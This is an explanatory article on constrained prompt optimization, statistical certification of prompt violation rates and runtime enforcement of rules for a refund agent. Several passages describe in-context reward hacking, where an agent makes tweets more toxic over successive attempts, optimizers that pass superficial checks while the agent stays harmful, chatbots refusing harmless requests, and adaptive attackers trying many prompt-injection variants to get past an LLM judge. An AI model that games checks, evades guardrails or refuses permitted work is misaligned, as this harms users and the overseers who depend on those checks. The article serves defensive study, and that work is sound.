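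Li and colleagues prove that the probability of missing the best acceptable prompt falls exponentially with the number of tests. The proof assumes that average scores are a linear function of known numerical features of the prompts. The method needs more tests when the best prompt is close to the limit. It recovered more than 80 percent of the best acceptable prompt's performance on one summarization benchmark and more than 90 percent on another, while simpler methods recovered 20 to 50 percent. But it only selects from existing prompts and doesn't show how to write better ones.

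### An adaptive weight: constraint-aware CAPO

Dong and colleagues combine a threshold with a search that writes new prompts. They state the problem as:

maximize R(p) subject to Cᵢ(p) ≤ τᵢ for every rule i

Here p is a prompt, R(p) is its average reward, Cᵢ(p) is its average cost under rule i, and τᵢ is the threshold for that cost. CAPO ranks prompts by a score known as a Lagrangian:

J(p, λ) = R(p) − Σ λᵢ (Cᵢ(p) − τᵢ)

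Each rule has its own weight λᵢ. After each round, CAPO measures the costs of the best prompt or prompts under the current score and updates every weight:

λᵢ ← λᵢ + β (measured cost − τᵢ), kept between 0 and a maximum

The step size β controls how quickly the weights change. Violating a constraint raises its weight, and a cost below the limit lowers it. In the customer-service experiments, all weights started at 1, β was 4 and the maximum was 10.

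The search otherwise resembles GEPA's. In each of up to six rounds, CAPO samples four prompts, favoring those with high scores, and has a model write two new versions of each. The model receives examples of failures grouped by rule, along with the current weights, so that it concentrates on the most heavily weighted rules. CAPO then keeps the six highest-scoring prompts.

For A and B, the Lagrangian produces the same winners as the table above, because the threshold adds the same amount to both scores, but the weight now changes between rounds. Suppose it starts at 0.5 and the pool contains only these two prompts. A wins, and its cost is 0.07 above the limit, so the weight rises by 4 × 0.07 to 0.78. B wins the next round, and its cost is 0.01 below the limit, so the weight falls by 0.04 to 0.74. A then wins again, which raises the weight to 1.02, and B wins the next seven rounds, which bring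 the weight back to 0.74.

From then on, A wins one round in every eight, so the average cost is (0.12 + 7 × 0.04) / 8 = 0.05. That average meets the limit, but a company can deploy only one prompt. If the search stopped in a round that A won, the selected prompt would be A, which exceeds the limit.

Dong and colleagues' convergence bound also concerns an average over rounds. Their proof represents prompts as points in a continuous space and bounds how far the average point is from the optimum, but the wording of actual prompts can't be averaged. The proof assumes that the score has a single smooth peak in this space and that rewrites move toward it on average. In tests of one trained rewriter, the rewrites tended to move in the right direction, but the tests did not estimate how strongly.

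A gap like the one that hides prompt C can occur with real prompts, though not in the idealized space, and adjusting the weight would then never make C the winner. Dong and colleagues' experiments also included a step they call feasibility gating, which presumably favors prompts that meet every limit. This step could select C if C were still in the pool.

### Six customer-service settings

Dong and colleagues ran their main experiment on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to complete customer-service tasks under a company policy. They tested GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 in three domains (airline, retail and telecom). The reward was the share of completed tasks. The three costs, none of which is a safety rule, were the number of transfers to human staff, the number of extra tool calls compared with a reference solution, and the length of the prompt.

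They based the limits on how the original prompt performed on training tasks and fixed them before the search. Every method received the same measurements:

| Method | Treatment of the limits | Settings in which it met every limit |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | None | 1 of 6 |
| APO, which rewrites prompts from written criticism | Fixed, equal weights | 1 of 6 |
| GEPA | Fixed, equal weights | 1 of 6 |
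| MOPO, an evolutionary optimizer | Pareto ranking | 0 of 6 |
| CAPO without score-based sampling of prompts to rewrite | Adaptive weights | 3 of 6 |
| CAPO | Adaptive weights | 6 of 6 |

CAPO also completed more tasks than the original prompt in four settings. With GPT-5 mini in the airline domain, for example, completion rose from 25 to 45 percent. But with GPT-5.1 in the same domain, the paper's table shows a fall from 55 to 45 percent. This contradicts the statement in the paper's text that the best acceptable CAPO prompt at least matched the original in every setting.

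The test sets were small, with 20 airline tasks, 40 retail tasks and 40 telecom tasks, so a single airline task accounts for five percentage points. CAPO's airline prompt for GPT-5 mini used 104.9 percent more tool calls than the reference, just under the limit of 105 percent. The standard error was about 9 points, so the prompt could easily have exceeded the limit on another 20 tasks.

MOPO also came closer to meeting the limits than its zero suggests. In both telecom settings, it missed only the limit on prompt length. One of those prompts had 5,016 characters against a limit of 5,000, which the developer could have fixed by deleting a few words. GEPA and APO might have done better with tuned weights, although the right weights would probably have differed between settings.

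When Dong and colleagues say a prompt meets every limit, they mean that it did so on the evaluation set, not that it is guaranteed to do so across the wider population of tasks. A claim about the true violation rate would need a separate statistical test.

### Chatbots and private information

In a second study, the chatbot had to solve school mathematics problems while staying within limits on long answers, compliance with harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and errors in counting letters. The table shows the results in percent.

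| Method | Correct answers | Long answers (limit 15) | Harmful requests not refused (limit 5) | Counting errors (limit 10) | Harmless requests refused (limit 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 93.0 | 78.1 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 17.2 |
| APO | 88.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 12.5 |
| GEPA | 92.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 5.5 | 15.6 |
| MOPO | 89.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 13.3 |
| CAPO without score-based sampling | 92.2 | 0 | 3.1 | 9.4 | 10.2 |
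| CAPO | 89.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.5 | 7.8 |

Only the two versions of CAPO met all four limits. The other optimizers failed because their prompts made the chatbot refuse too many harmless requests. Every method, including the original prompt, met the safety limit, so the study doesn't show that CAPO can make an unsafe chatbot safe.

A threshold also allows the search to make a rule's results worse, as long as they stay within the limit. With the original prompt, the chatbot failed to refuse one of 128 harmful requests. With the prompt from the version of CAPO without score-based sampling, it failed to refuse four, which was still within the limit. The difference may be due to chance, but a company that wants no decline in safety should set the limit at the original prompt's failure rate.

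CAPO's chosen prompt forbids directly usable instructions for real-world harm, but it also tells the model to reformulate borderline requests "rather than refusing outright". That probably helps explain the drop in false refusals. The 128 test requests provide little evidence of how well this instruction works against more inventive harmful requests.

A third study concerned requests to an outside model that might reveal private information. The reward was the overall quality of the privacy-preserving work, and the constraint was that the model break formatting and content instructions on IFBench in no more than 60 percent of cases. CAPO raised the quality score from 46.1 to 78.2 and met the constraint, but the model still broke instructions in 55.6 percent of cases. "Feasible" means only that the measured values are within the limits the developer chose.

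### Noisy measurements and unreachable limits

CAPO uses measured costs to adjust its weights. To test how much measurement errors matter, Dong and colleagues added random noise to the measurements used for feasibility gating and weight updates. The table shows which limits the resulting GPT-5 mini prompts broke in the final evaluation.

| Domain | No noise | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 2 |
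|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | None | Tool calls | Tool calls |
| Retail | None | None | Tool calls |
| Telecom | None | Transfers | Tool calls |

Two of the three domains broke a limit with the milder noise, and all three did with the stronger noise. Even the milder noise was large compared with some limits, such as the retail limit of 0.15 transfers per conversation. But CAPO still ranked the prompts by their accurate costs. If a company's only checker is imperfect, the checker's errors affect the ranking too.

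Random noise is also easier to handle than a consistent bias, because it averages out over many measurements. Suppose a model checks the refund notes for private information and misses half of all leaks. A prompt with a measured leak rate of 0.05 has a true rate of 0.10, and a longer search doesn't correct the error.

The step size also matters. In the airline domain, Dong and colleagues tried values of 0.5, 2, 4 and 8, and only their default of 4 produced a prompt that met the limit on tool calls. With the other three, the agent used 127.9 percent more calls than the reference. The perfect record in the main experiment may therefore depend partly on this setting.

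With the airline limit tightened to 50 percent extra tool calls, the search never found a prompt that met it. The weight for tool calls rose to its maximum of 10, but the agent still made 91.8 percent more calls than the reference. The weight also pushed the search toward an agent that transferred customers to people 95 times per 100 conversations, compared with 5 under the standard limits.

CAPO still returned the prompt with the highest Lagrangian score in that case. Like DSPy's BestOfN, it fails open, so the developer has to check the new prompt against the limits again before deployment and keep the old one if the new one breaks them.

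A second version of the method, DCAPO, trains the rewriting model on the results of its earlier edits. It met every limit in all three domains with two Qwen3 models. But a rewriter trained on telecom tasks missed the limit on tool calls in both other domains when used there without further training.

The method doesn't suit a rule that allows no violations, such as Rule 3. With a threshold of zero, the weight could never fall, because no cost can be below zero. Dong and colleagues say prompt optimization does not replace hard safeguards for irreversible or high-stakes actions. They also warn that an optimizer could satisfy superficial checks while the agent remains harmful outside the tests, and they recommend human review and monitoring after deployment.

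### Searching over actions instead of prompts

An agent can also gradually start violating limits as it repeatedly tries to improve its own output, which researchers call in-context reward hacking. For example, an agent that rewrites tweets to attract more attention may make them more toxic with each attempt, even though nobody has changed its prompt or asked for toxic tweets.

*LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), short for LLM-based Constraint Optimization, applies an evolutionary search to an agent's answers and actions at run time. A model first writes three to five safety constraints for the task, such as "do not delete protected files". It then proposes several candidates, combines the best ones and alters the weak ones. GPT-4o ranks the results for safety and usefulness, and the system halts if every candidate violates the constraints.

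GPT-4's tweets became more toxic over successive attempts in 76.0 percent of runs without protection and 36.7 percent with LCO. In simulated tool-use tasks, LCO reduced the rate of unsafe behavior from 22.2 to 7.0 percent. Its benefit over simpler methods was less consistent. With GPT-3.5, a prompt telling the model to put safety first also resulted in a 7.0 percent rate on the tool-use tasks and scored higher for helpfulness, at 8.41 compared with 6.24 for LCO.

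If every candidate is unsafe and GPT-4o flags them all, LCO carries out none of them. But one model writes the constraints and another judges whether the candidates obey them, so LCO can still carry out a harmful action if the constraints omit a danger or the second model misses a violation.

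## Certifying a prompt's violation rate

A prompt whose violation rate stays within a limit on its test set may still exceed that limit on new inputs, especially if a search picked it from many candidates. Statistical methods can account for both chance and selection, so a developer can state an upper bound on the true violation rate and the probability that the bound is wrong.

### An upper bound for one prompt

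Suppose the refund company runs one prompt on 100 randomly chosen conversations and finds no violations of Rule 4, which bans other people's private information from the note. The company still needs to know how high the true violation rate could be.

The Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which dates from 1934, is the highest true rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. If the test finds k violations in n trials, the bound is the rate u at which k or fewer violations would occur with probability β, the chance of error that the developer accepts. With no violations, the calculation is short:

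(1 − u)ⁿ = β, so u = 1 − β^(1/n)

For 100 trials and an error of 5 percent, u is about 3.0 percent, so the company can state with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is at most 3.0 percent.

Violations in the sample raise the upper bound. In the earlier comparison of prompts, prompt B broke Rule 4 in 4 percent of conversations, within the company's limit of 5 percent. If the company measured that rate on 100 conversations, the upper bound is 8.9 percent, which is over the limit, so the company can't certify the prompt. To certify it, the company would need to measure the same 4 percent rate on more than 1,300 conversations.

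### Choosing among many prompts

The calculation assumes that the company chose the prompt before it saw the results. If it instead tests 20 prompts in 100 trials each, and every prompt has a true violation rate of 4 percent, any one prompt has only a 1.7 percent chance of producing no violations. But the chance that at least one produces none is 29 percent if their results are independent. The company would then pick that prompt and report a bound of 3.0 percent, which is below the true rate.

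Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much this kind of selection inflates scores. They ran the prompt optimizer GEPA with only 16 validation examples and scored its chosen prompts on 600 held-out examples. On a question-sorting task, the validation score rose by 38.8 points and the held-out score by 19.2. On a set of banking queries, the gains were 18.8 and 1.2 points. With 256 validation examples, the two measurements differed by at most 3 points.

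The gap isn't always so large. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports that 17 optimized prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on validation data and 5.2 on test data. Selection can also make an optimizer look worse than it is. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), the best-scoring discarded prompt in each run seemed to beat the optimizer's choice by 0.021 on average, but correcting for selection reduced this advantage to −0.001. These studies measured task scores, but a violation rate is also an average over examples, so if a search favors prompts with low measured violation rates, those rates will tend to be too low.

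The Bonferroni correction divides the total permitted error equally among the candidates. With 20 prompts and a total error of 10 percent, each prompt's bound is allowed a 0.5 percent chance of failing. The chance that at least one bound fails is then at most 20 × 0.5 percent, or 10 percent, even if the prompts' results are correlated. A prompt with no violations in 100 trials then has an upper bound of about 5.2 percent on its violation rate.

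The table shows how many trials without a violation a developer needs to certify a given limit.

| Limit on the violation rate | One prompt, 5 percent error | 20 prompts, 10 percent total error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 59 | 104 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 528 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 5,296 |

Increasing the number of candidate prompts from 20 to 1,000 raises the number of trials needed for a 1 percent limit only from 528 to 917. Stricter limits require many more trials. With 20 candidates, a single violation would raise the number needed from 528 to about 740.

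Testing only the winning prompt on unused examples needs no correction for the number of candidates, but if the winner fails, no other prompt has been certified. Hu and Tang tried a small version of this check, scoring the first and last prompts of a search on 64 unused examples. This check removed the average bias in the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

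### Learn then Test and Prompt Risk Control

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turned these corrections into a general procedure for choosing a machine-learning system's settings. For each candidate setting, the procedure starts from the hypothesis that the error rate exceeds the limit. It certifies the candidate only if the data reject that hypothesis after a correction for multiple tests, and it returns nothing if no candidate passes.

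The guarantee covers all the certified candidates at once, so the developer may choose any of them, even by comparing their performance on the same data. Instead of using Bonferroni, the developer can test the candidates in an order fixed beforehand and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full permitted error. This works well if the developer can guess which candidates are safest, but if the first one tested fails, none are certified.

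In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) applied the procedure to a fixed list of prompts. The procedure can limit the worst outcomes instead of the average. In one experiment, they wanted 95 percent confidence that at least 92.5 percent of a chatbot's replies would score no more than 0.05 for toxicity. They tested 20 prompts on 3,500 examples. The prompt with the highest helpfulness score broke the toxicity limit on new test data, while the most helpful certified prompt met it.

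### CPS: generate the prompts, then certify them

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, combine certification with automatic prompt writing. The prompts configure a judge, a general-purpose language model that reads a text and answers BLOCK or ALLOW. The developer sets a limit on the share of attacks the judge misses, and the goal is to find the prompt that meets this limit and wrongly blocks the fewest harmless texts.

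Their simpler method, Certified Prompt Search (CPS), keeps the search and the certification apart:

1. Draw 20 random samples from the training data and run GEPA on each, which produces 20 prompts.
2. Test every prompt on attacks from a separate certification set.
3. Compute each prompt's Clopper–Pearson bound with the Bonferroni correction, and keep the prompts whose bound is within the limit.
4. Of those, choose the prompt that passes the most harmless texts in the certification set.

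GEPA never uses the certification set, so the 20 candidates are fixed before certification begins. The total permitted error in the experiments was 10 percent.

The smaller the certification set, the further below the limit a prompt's miss rate has to be. BIPIA, a collection of texts with attacks hidden in some of them, supplied 903 attacks for certification. To meet a 10 percent limit, a CPS prompt could miss about 67 of these, or 7.4 percent. Deepset, a smaller collection of direct attacks, supplied 149, of which a prompt could miss five, or 3.4 percent. If none of the 20 prompts does this well, CPS returns no prompt.

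### CRISP: search with a reusable holdout

Any new prompts written in light of the certification results would depend on the certification data, so the Bonferroni correction for 20 fixed candidates would no longer apply. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues point out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) that standard statistical theory assumes a fixed set of hypotheses, whereas in practice analysts form new ones after looking at the data.

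A developer could use fresh examples for every new prompt, but the data needed would grow in proportion to the number of prompts. A reusable holdout is a set of examples that the search can consult repeatedly, but only through software that limits what the search learns. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why this works partly by counting possible answers. If the search receives only a yes or no from each of ten checks, there are at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences of answers, and the developer can correct for all of them. If each check instead revealed exactly how many of 903 attacks a prompt missed, there would be more than 10²⁹ sequences.

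Jawad and colleagues' second method, CRISP, uses this idea. Each round makes up to two new prompts. A model rewrites the best certified prompt to let through more harmless texts, and rewrites the most promising uncertified prompt to catch more attacks. The examples in these rewriting requests come only from the training data. CRISP then evaluates each new prompt with a version of Guess and Check, a procedure from Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*:

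1. **Guess.** Compute an upper bound on the missed-attack rate from the training data. If it exceeds the limit, reject the prompt without using the holdout.
2. **Check.** Otherwise, compute the bound from the held-out attacks. If the training bound is higher, release the training bound. The search learns only that the check succeeded.
3. **Round.** If the check fails, release a coarsely rounded version of the held-out rate plus a safety margin. If the remaining error budget is too small for any valid rounding, stop the search.

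The training set is a third the size of the certification set, so its bounds are usually wider. That should help many checks succeed, unless the prompt overfits the training examples.

The proof that CRISP's bounds remain valid relies on a thought experiment in which the search is run in advance for every possible sequence of answers. The result is a tree of prompts, with one branch for each possible answer to a check. The training data and the rewriting model's random choices determine the whole tree, so the held-out attacks affect only which path the real search takes. Each prompt in the tree can therefore have its own Clopper–Pearson bound, as if the developer had chosen that prompt beforehand. The chance that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of the bounds' individual error probabilities.

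CRISP keeps that sum within the total of 10 percent by allowing less error for later checks. If all earlier checks have succeeded, check k is allowed about 3.7/k² percent, which is 3.7 percent for the first check, 0.9 for the second and 0.04 for the tenth. These add up to at most about 6.1 percent however long the search runs, and the rest of the 10 percent covers sequences in which some checks fail. A failed check returns a rounded number instead of a yes, so it creates more branches and leaves less error for each branch.

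CRISP doesn't use the harmless texts in the certification set until the search ends, so they are still unused when it makes its final choice among the certified prompts.

### What the experiments found

Jawad and colleagues tested two judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 mini, on BIPIA and Deepset with limits of 10, 20 and 30 percent. CPS found a certifiable prompt in eight of these 12 settings, and CRISP found one in all 12. Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on separate test data, both in these settings and on two further tasks, in which the judge checked for leaked system prompts and disclosures of sensitive information.

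The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini on BIPIA, in percent.

| Limit on missed attacks | Attacks missed, CPS | Harmless texts passed, CPS | Attacks missed, CRISP | Harmless texts passed, CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 84 | 2 | 58 |
| 20 | 12 | 86 | 11 | 86 |
| 30 | 25 | 88 | 20 | 86 |

Relaxing CRISP's limit from 10 to 30 percent raised the share of harmless texts that passed from 58 to 86 percent. But CPS passed 84 percent even at the 10 percent limit, so most of the 28-point difference came from CRISP's search rather than the limit. CRISP also has to satisfy its bound on the training set, which contained only 301 attacks. By the tenth successful check, a prompt could miss only about 4 percent of them, which probably led CRISP to an overly cautious prompt.

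Without a limit, GEPA's prompt for the same judge passed 90 percent of harmless texts and missed 33 percent of attacks. PIGuard, a model trained specifically to detect such attacks, passed 86 percent and missed 15 percent. CRISP's prompt at the 20 percent limit passed as many harmless texts as PIGuard and missed slightly fewer attacks.

One successful test can't show how often a certificate is wrong, so Jawad and colleagues repeated the CRISP experiment on 50 random divisions of BIPIA. At the 20 percent limit, CRISP certified a prompt in 49 cases, and all 49 prompts stayed within the limit on test data. At the 30 percent limit, it certified a prompt in all 50 cases, and all 50 stayed within the limit. The guarantee allows failures in about 10 percent of cases, so the bounds appear conservative. However, the divisions overlap because they came from the same pool of about 1,500 attacks, which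 makes them weaker evidence than 50 separate collections would be.

The limits are loose for a security system, since even the strictest allows the judge to miss one attack in ten. With 20 candidates and BIPIA's 903 certification attacks, a prompt that missed none could be certified only to a miss rate of at most about 0.6 percent. Certifying a limit of one in a thousand would require almost six times as many attacks and no misses.

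A developer can also invalidate the certificate by repeating the procedure until it succeeds. If CPS finds nothing and the developer writes another 20 prompts after studying the results, the original correction doesn't cover the new ones. A developer can safely compare several limits with CPS, because its 20 bounds hold simultaneously whatever the limit is. CRISP runs a new search for each limit, and each search has its own 10 percent chance of error. A company that ran three searches on the same data and picked its favorite could have up to a 30 percent chance of error.

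### What the certificate does not cover

The certificate assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the certification data. A judge certified on English emails may miss more attacks in French ones, and a new kind of attack can suddenly raise the violation rate. Zollo and colleagues partly correct for changed inputs by estimating how common each type of certification example is among the new inputs and adjusting the bound accordingly. Their method requires only an unlabeled sample of the new inputs.

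The adjustment was tested by moving from ordinary chatbot conversations to deliberately harmful requests. The median toxicity score on the harmful requests was 0.00083, slightly above the unadjusted bound of 0.00078. The adjusted bound of 0.01541 held, but it was almost 19 times the measured value.

Attackers who adapt to the judge are a harder problem, since the developer has no sample of what they will write next. An attacker may also try many versions of the same attack and needs only one to get through. Jawad and colleagues simulated this with 30 attacks from BIPIA and up to 100 versions of each. With GEPA's prompt, at least one version got past the judge for 80 percent of the attacks. With the CRISP prompt certified at 10 percent, this happened for at most 7 percent, or two of the 30 attacks. The certificate doesn't guarantee this result, and 30 attacks are too few to support a strong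 claim about others.

A certificate also applies to only one combination of prompt, model and settings. If a vendor updates the model, the same prompt may produce different verdicts, and the developer needs a new certificate. The new test should use new examples, because the old ones helped to select the prompt.

The certificate also gives no guarantee about any particular text. Jawad and colleagues ran the judge at a temperature of 0, so if an attacker finds one message that the judge misses, that message may work every time, even though the average rate is within the limit.

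The certified prompt in these experiments configures a validator, so a developer can combine it with the other methods. Suppose the refund company certifies a judge that misses at most 10 percent of notes that break Rule 4, and the agent's violation rate is at most 8.9 percent. Then at most 0.10 × 8.9, or about 0.9 percent, of calls would both break the rule and get past the judge on a single attempt. The chances that each bound is wrong add up, so a 10 percent chance for the judge's bound and a 5 percent chance for the agent's leave 85 percent confidence in the combined figure. The judge's certification examples must also resemble the violations that this agent produces.

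Constrained decoding can also improve the judge. Jawad and colleagues' software treats any reply it can't parse as ALLOW, so it fails open. A mask that permits only the words BLOCK and ALLOW would prevent unparseable replies. But because a mask can change a model's answers, the company would have to certify the judge with the mask in place.

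## Which rules each method can enforce, alone and together

In computer security, the theory of run-time enforcement concerns monitors, which are programs that observe another program's actions and step in before one of them breaks a rule. This theory explains why masks, validators and prompts can enforce different rules, and why none of the three can fully enforce certain rules.

### What a monitor can enforce

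Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that can only stop a program before its next step, as firewalls and most operating-system protections do. Because such a monitor must judge a run by the steps so far, Schneider proved that it can enforce a rule only if every violation occurs after finitely many steps and no later steps can undo it. Such rules are called safety properties. "Never refund more than the customer paid" is one, because an excessive refund breaks it immediately.

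"Every promised refund is eventually paid" is not a safety property, because an agent that hasn't paid yet could still pay at the next step. In Schneider's example, a seller has received a customer's money. A monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but the seller can comply by doing nothing. Adding a deadline in seconds turns such a rule into a safety property, but the monitor still can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing.

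In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) also let the monitor hold back actions and insert new ones. The monitor can then queue a program's actions while the program continues as if they had been carried out, and release them once the whole sequence is acceptable, much as a database commits a transaction. If every run ends and doing nothing is acceptable, such a monitor can enforce any rule that software can check. A refund system could hold back the message "Your refund is on its way" until the payment has gone through.

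A monitor can't hold back an action if its decision depends on how the outside world reacts to that action. Ligatti and colleagues point out that it can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send the email. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Shawn Ray, 2026) applies the theory to agents whose actions are irreversible. No gate in front of the payment function can guarantee that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, because the money has already gone by the time the confirmation is due. Blocking the payment would also block the runs in which the confirmation would have followed.

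Shawn Ray proves that a gate that doesn't alter acceptable runs can enforce only safety properties, and only those for which software can recognize an acceptable start to a run. These include limits on running totals, such as a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, which requires one counter per recipient. Similarly, one counter per order would stop two agents from refunding the same order twice.

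Some rules apply only across many runs. A company may want to approve refunds at the same rate in every neighborhood, but no individual refund breaks that rule. Schneider's monitors check each run separately, so they can't enforce it. A prompt optimizer can at least penalize differences in approval rates, because it already measures averages over many runs.

### Masks, validators and prompts in this theory

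A validator that withholds the output until it is complete only has to test the finished text. The engine that computes a mask has to check at every step whether the unfinished text can still become acceptable, which is harder.

Suppose a call must list different items from an order whose prices add up to exactly 170 dollars, and the order contains items at 35, 60, 85 and 110 dollars. A validator checks this by adding up the finished list. A mask has to exclude 35 and 85 from the start, because only 60 and 110 add up to 170. The engine has to search the possible combinations to find this out, and their number doubles with each item added to the order.

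For some rules, no algorithm can compute the mask. Suppose a valid text consists of a computer program followed by a complete record of that program running until it stops. A validator can check the record by repeating each step. But once the model has written the program, a valid ending exists only if that program stops, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

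With a length limit, the engine could in principle answer the question by trying every continuation that fits, although there are usually far too many. The limit also creates new dead ends, where a text could still become valid but not in the tokens that remain. Zhang and colleagues mention budget-aware masking, which excludes tokens that lead to them.

A prompt isn't a monitor, because Schneider's definition excludes any mechanism that changes a program before it runs. Even the wider class Schneider describes requires the changed program to behave like the original, except that it stops before a violation. A new prompt can change everything the model does and need not stop anything. Prompts can therefore influence more than monitors can, including choices that nobody can specify exactly, such as when to ask a customer for a photo.

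### From a rule to a test

Each method needs the rule in a form that a computer can evaluate: a grammar for a mask, a check for a validator, and a metric for an optimizer. Schneider uses the example of a rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. A monitor enforces this rule only if its definition of "send" covers every way the program can send a message, including those deep in the system.

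Rule 4, which bans other people's private information from the refund note, has the same difficulty. A filter could block any name or address that isn't in the customer's own file, but it would allow a note about "the family with the blue door" and block a harmless mention of the delivery company's address.

Several recent papers argue that better engineering cannot close this gap for every rule. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a model that can produce any finite text and a guard that must block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one. They prove that such a guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always correctly determines whether a text is forbidden. One direction is almost immediate, because a perfect guard would itself be such an algorithm.

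If a policy is undecidable, every guard misclassifies infinitely many texts. A guard that blocks every forbidden text therefore also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. Policies that depend on whether a statement is true, or on what a program does when it runs, are undecidable in general.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which is unproven. Watching the program could reveal a violation but could never prove that it is safe. A time limit makes the rule checkable, but in the worst case the check takes about as long as running the program up to the limit.

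Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that in some settings no efficient filter can separate harmful outputs from safe ones, given standard cryptographic assumptions.

The papers largely accept the usual objection that these are worst cases and that a narrow domain often allows an exact rule. Amer and colleagues note that their theorem sets no minimum error rate in ordinary use, and they identify cases where exact enforcement is possible, including banned phrases, outputs of limited length and actions that software can intercept. Ball and colleagues concede that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to determine. In Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs, the typical program did not cause the problem, but programs designed to defeat the check did.

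This reply works better for actions than for meaning. If a note can have at most 250 characters, only finitely many notes are possible, so any fixed list of forbidden notes is decidable. But nobody can write that list for Rule 4, because whether a note violates it depends partly on what the reader already knows.

Amer and colleagues recommend writing such rules as a tolerated error rate for a specified kind of use and attacker. More computation may reduce errors without eliminating them. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt (2026) tested filters on a range of models and found that more filtering made harmful outputs rarer, but their rate leveled off above zero.

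A narrow domain can also reduce safety. Suppose the company enforces Rule 4 by replacing the free-text note with a fixed list of reasons. If a kettle then gives someone an electric shock, the agent may have no option more specific than "arrived damaged", and the company could overlook a dangerous defect. Amer and colleagues warn that withholding permitted information can hide a danger in this way.

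### The four refund rules compared

The table shows the three methods applied to the refund call. The grades for the optimized prompt assume that the company tested the final prompt on conversations that the search never used. Without that test, these grades fall to "measured on a test set".

| Rule | Method | Grade of assurance | What one has to trust | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
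| 1: valid call, listed action | Mask | By construction | The schema and the engine | A length limit or a refusal leaves no usable call |
| 1 | Validator | Checked before release | The parser and the schema | The application retries or releases nothing |
| 1 | Optimized prompt | Statistical | The sample of conversations | The payment program receives a malformed call |
| 2: at most 100 dollars | Mask | By construction | The pattern for the amount and the engine | The model writes a permitted amount, which may be wrong |
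| 2 | Validator | Checked before release | The comparison | The application retries or releases nothing |
| 2 | Optimized prompt | Statistical | The sample of conversations | The company pays more than 100 dollars |
| 3: no more than the customer paid | Mask | By construction, for the payment record used | The record, its age and the engine | An outdated record permits an overpayment |
| 3 | Validator | Checked before release | The record and its age | If the database is down, the application releases nothing |
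| 3 | Optimized prompt | Statistical | The sample of conversations | The company overpays |
| 4: nobody else's private information | Mask | None for free text; by construction for a fixed list of reasons | The list of reasons | Free text can leak anything; a list omits useful details |
| 4 | Validator (a model as judge) | Statistical | The labeled examples used to certify the judge | A missed leak enters the customer's file |
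| 4 | Optimized prompt | Statistical | The sample, and whoever counted the leaks | A leak enters the customer's file |

For Rule 3, the validator can look up the payment record later than the mask does, but the record can still change before the money moves. A check inside the payment function avoids this because the function can compare the balance and record the refund in a single database transaction.

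Many tools lack such a check. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where the tools carry out any well-formed call, even if the airline's policy forbids it. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78 percent of failures left the database in a wrong state without any error message. Adding four code checks that read the database before each change raised the share of completed tasks from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, and a repeat with three times as many runs found nearly the same gain. The checks added little in the retail tasks, where the tools already enforce their own conditions.

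Almost all of the airline gain came from a check on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it blocked a call. Another check was right in only 5 percent of its blocks. Code applies the same test every time, so a check that misstates the policy keeps blocking legitimate calls until somebody audits it. The software also failed open, meaning that it let a call proceed if a check crashed. The table's entries for validators assume that a crashed check blocks the call.

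The mask's entry for free text under Rule 4 is justified even though an engine could exclude the names of all other customers, because excluding names would enforce a different rule. This filter would block a harmless note whenever the customer shared a name with somebody else, and it would allow any description that used no names. A judge can recognize such descriptions, but it makes mistakes, so its grade is only statistical.

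### Combining the methods

Companies commonly use several of these methods at once. According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), industry practice has converged on layers that include input checks, structured decoding and output monitoring, with assurances that are mainly empirical. A refund agent could give each layer the rules it handles best:

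1. The optimized prompt explains the refund policy, and the model reasons in free text before it writes the call.
2. A mask limits the call to valid JSON, the listed actions, and amounts up to 100 dollars or the customer's payment, whichever is lower.
3. Code checks the call against the current database, including earlier refunds on the same order.
4. A judge reads the note.
5. The application pays only if step 3 passes, and saves the note only if step 4 passes. If a check fails or can't run, a person takes over.

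Schneider shows that several monitors working together enforce all their rules at once, so the company can write and test one check per rule. But each layer can block a call that all the others would accept. Suppose another check requires a full refund for faulty goods, and a 150-dollar oven arrives broken. No refund can satisfy both that check and the 100-dollar cap, so the agent needs the option to escalate.

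A developer with many rules may want software to check whether a set of rules will ever block anything. Shawn Ray proves that no program can do this for every rule set with two counters that can go down as well as up. The check is possible for caps and quotas, whose counters only go up.

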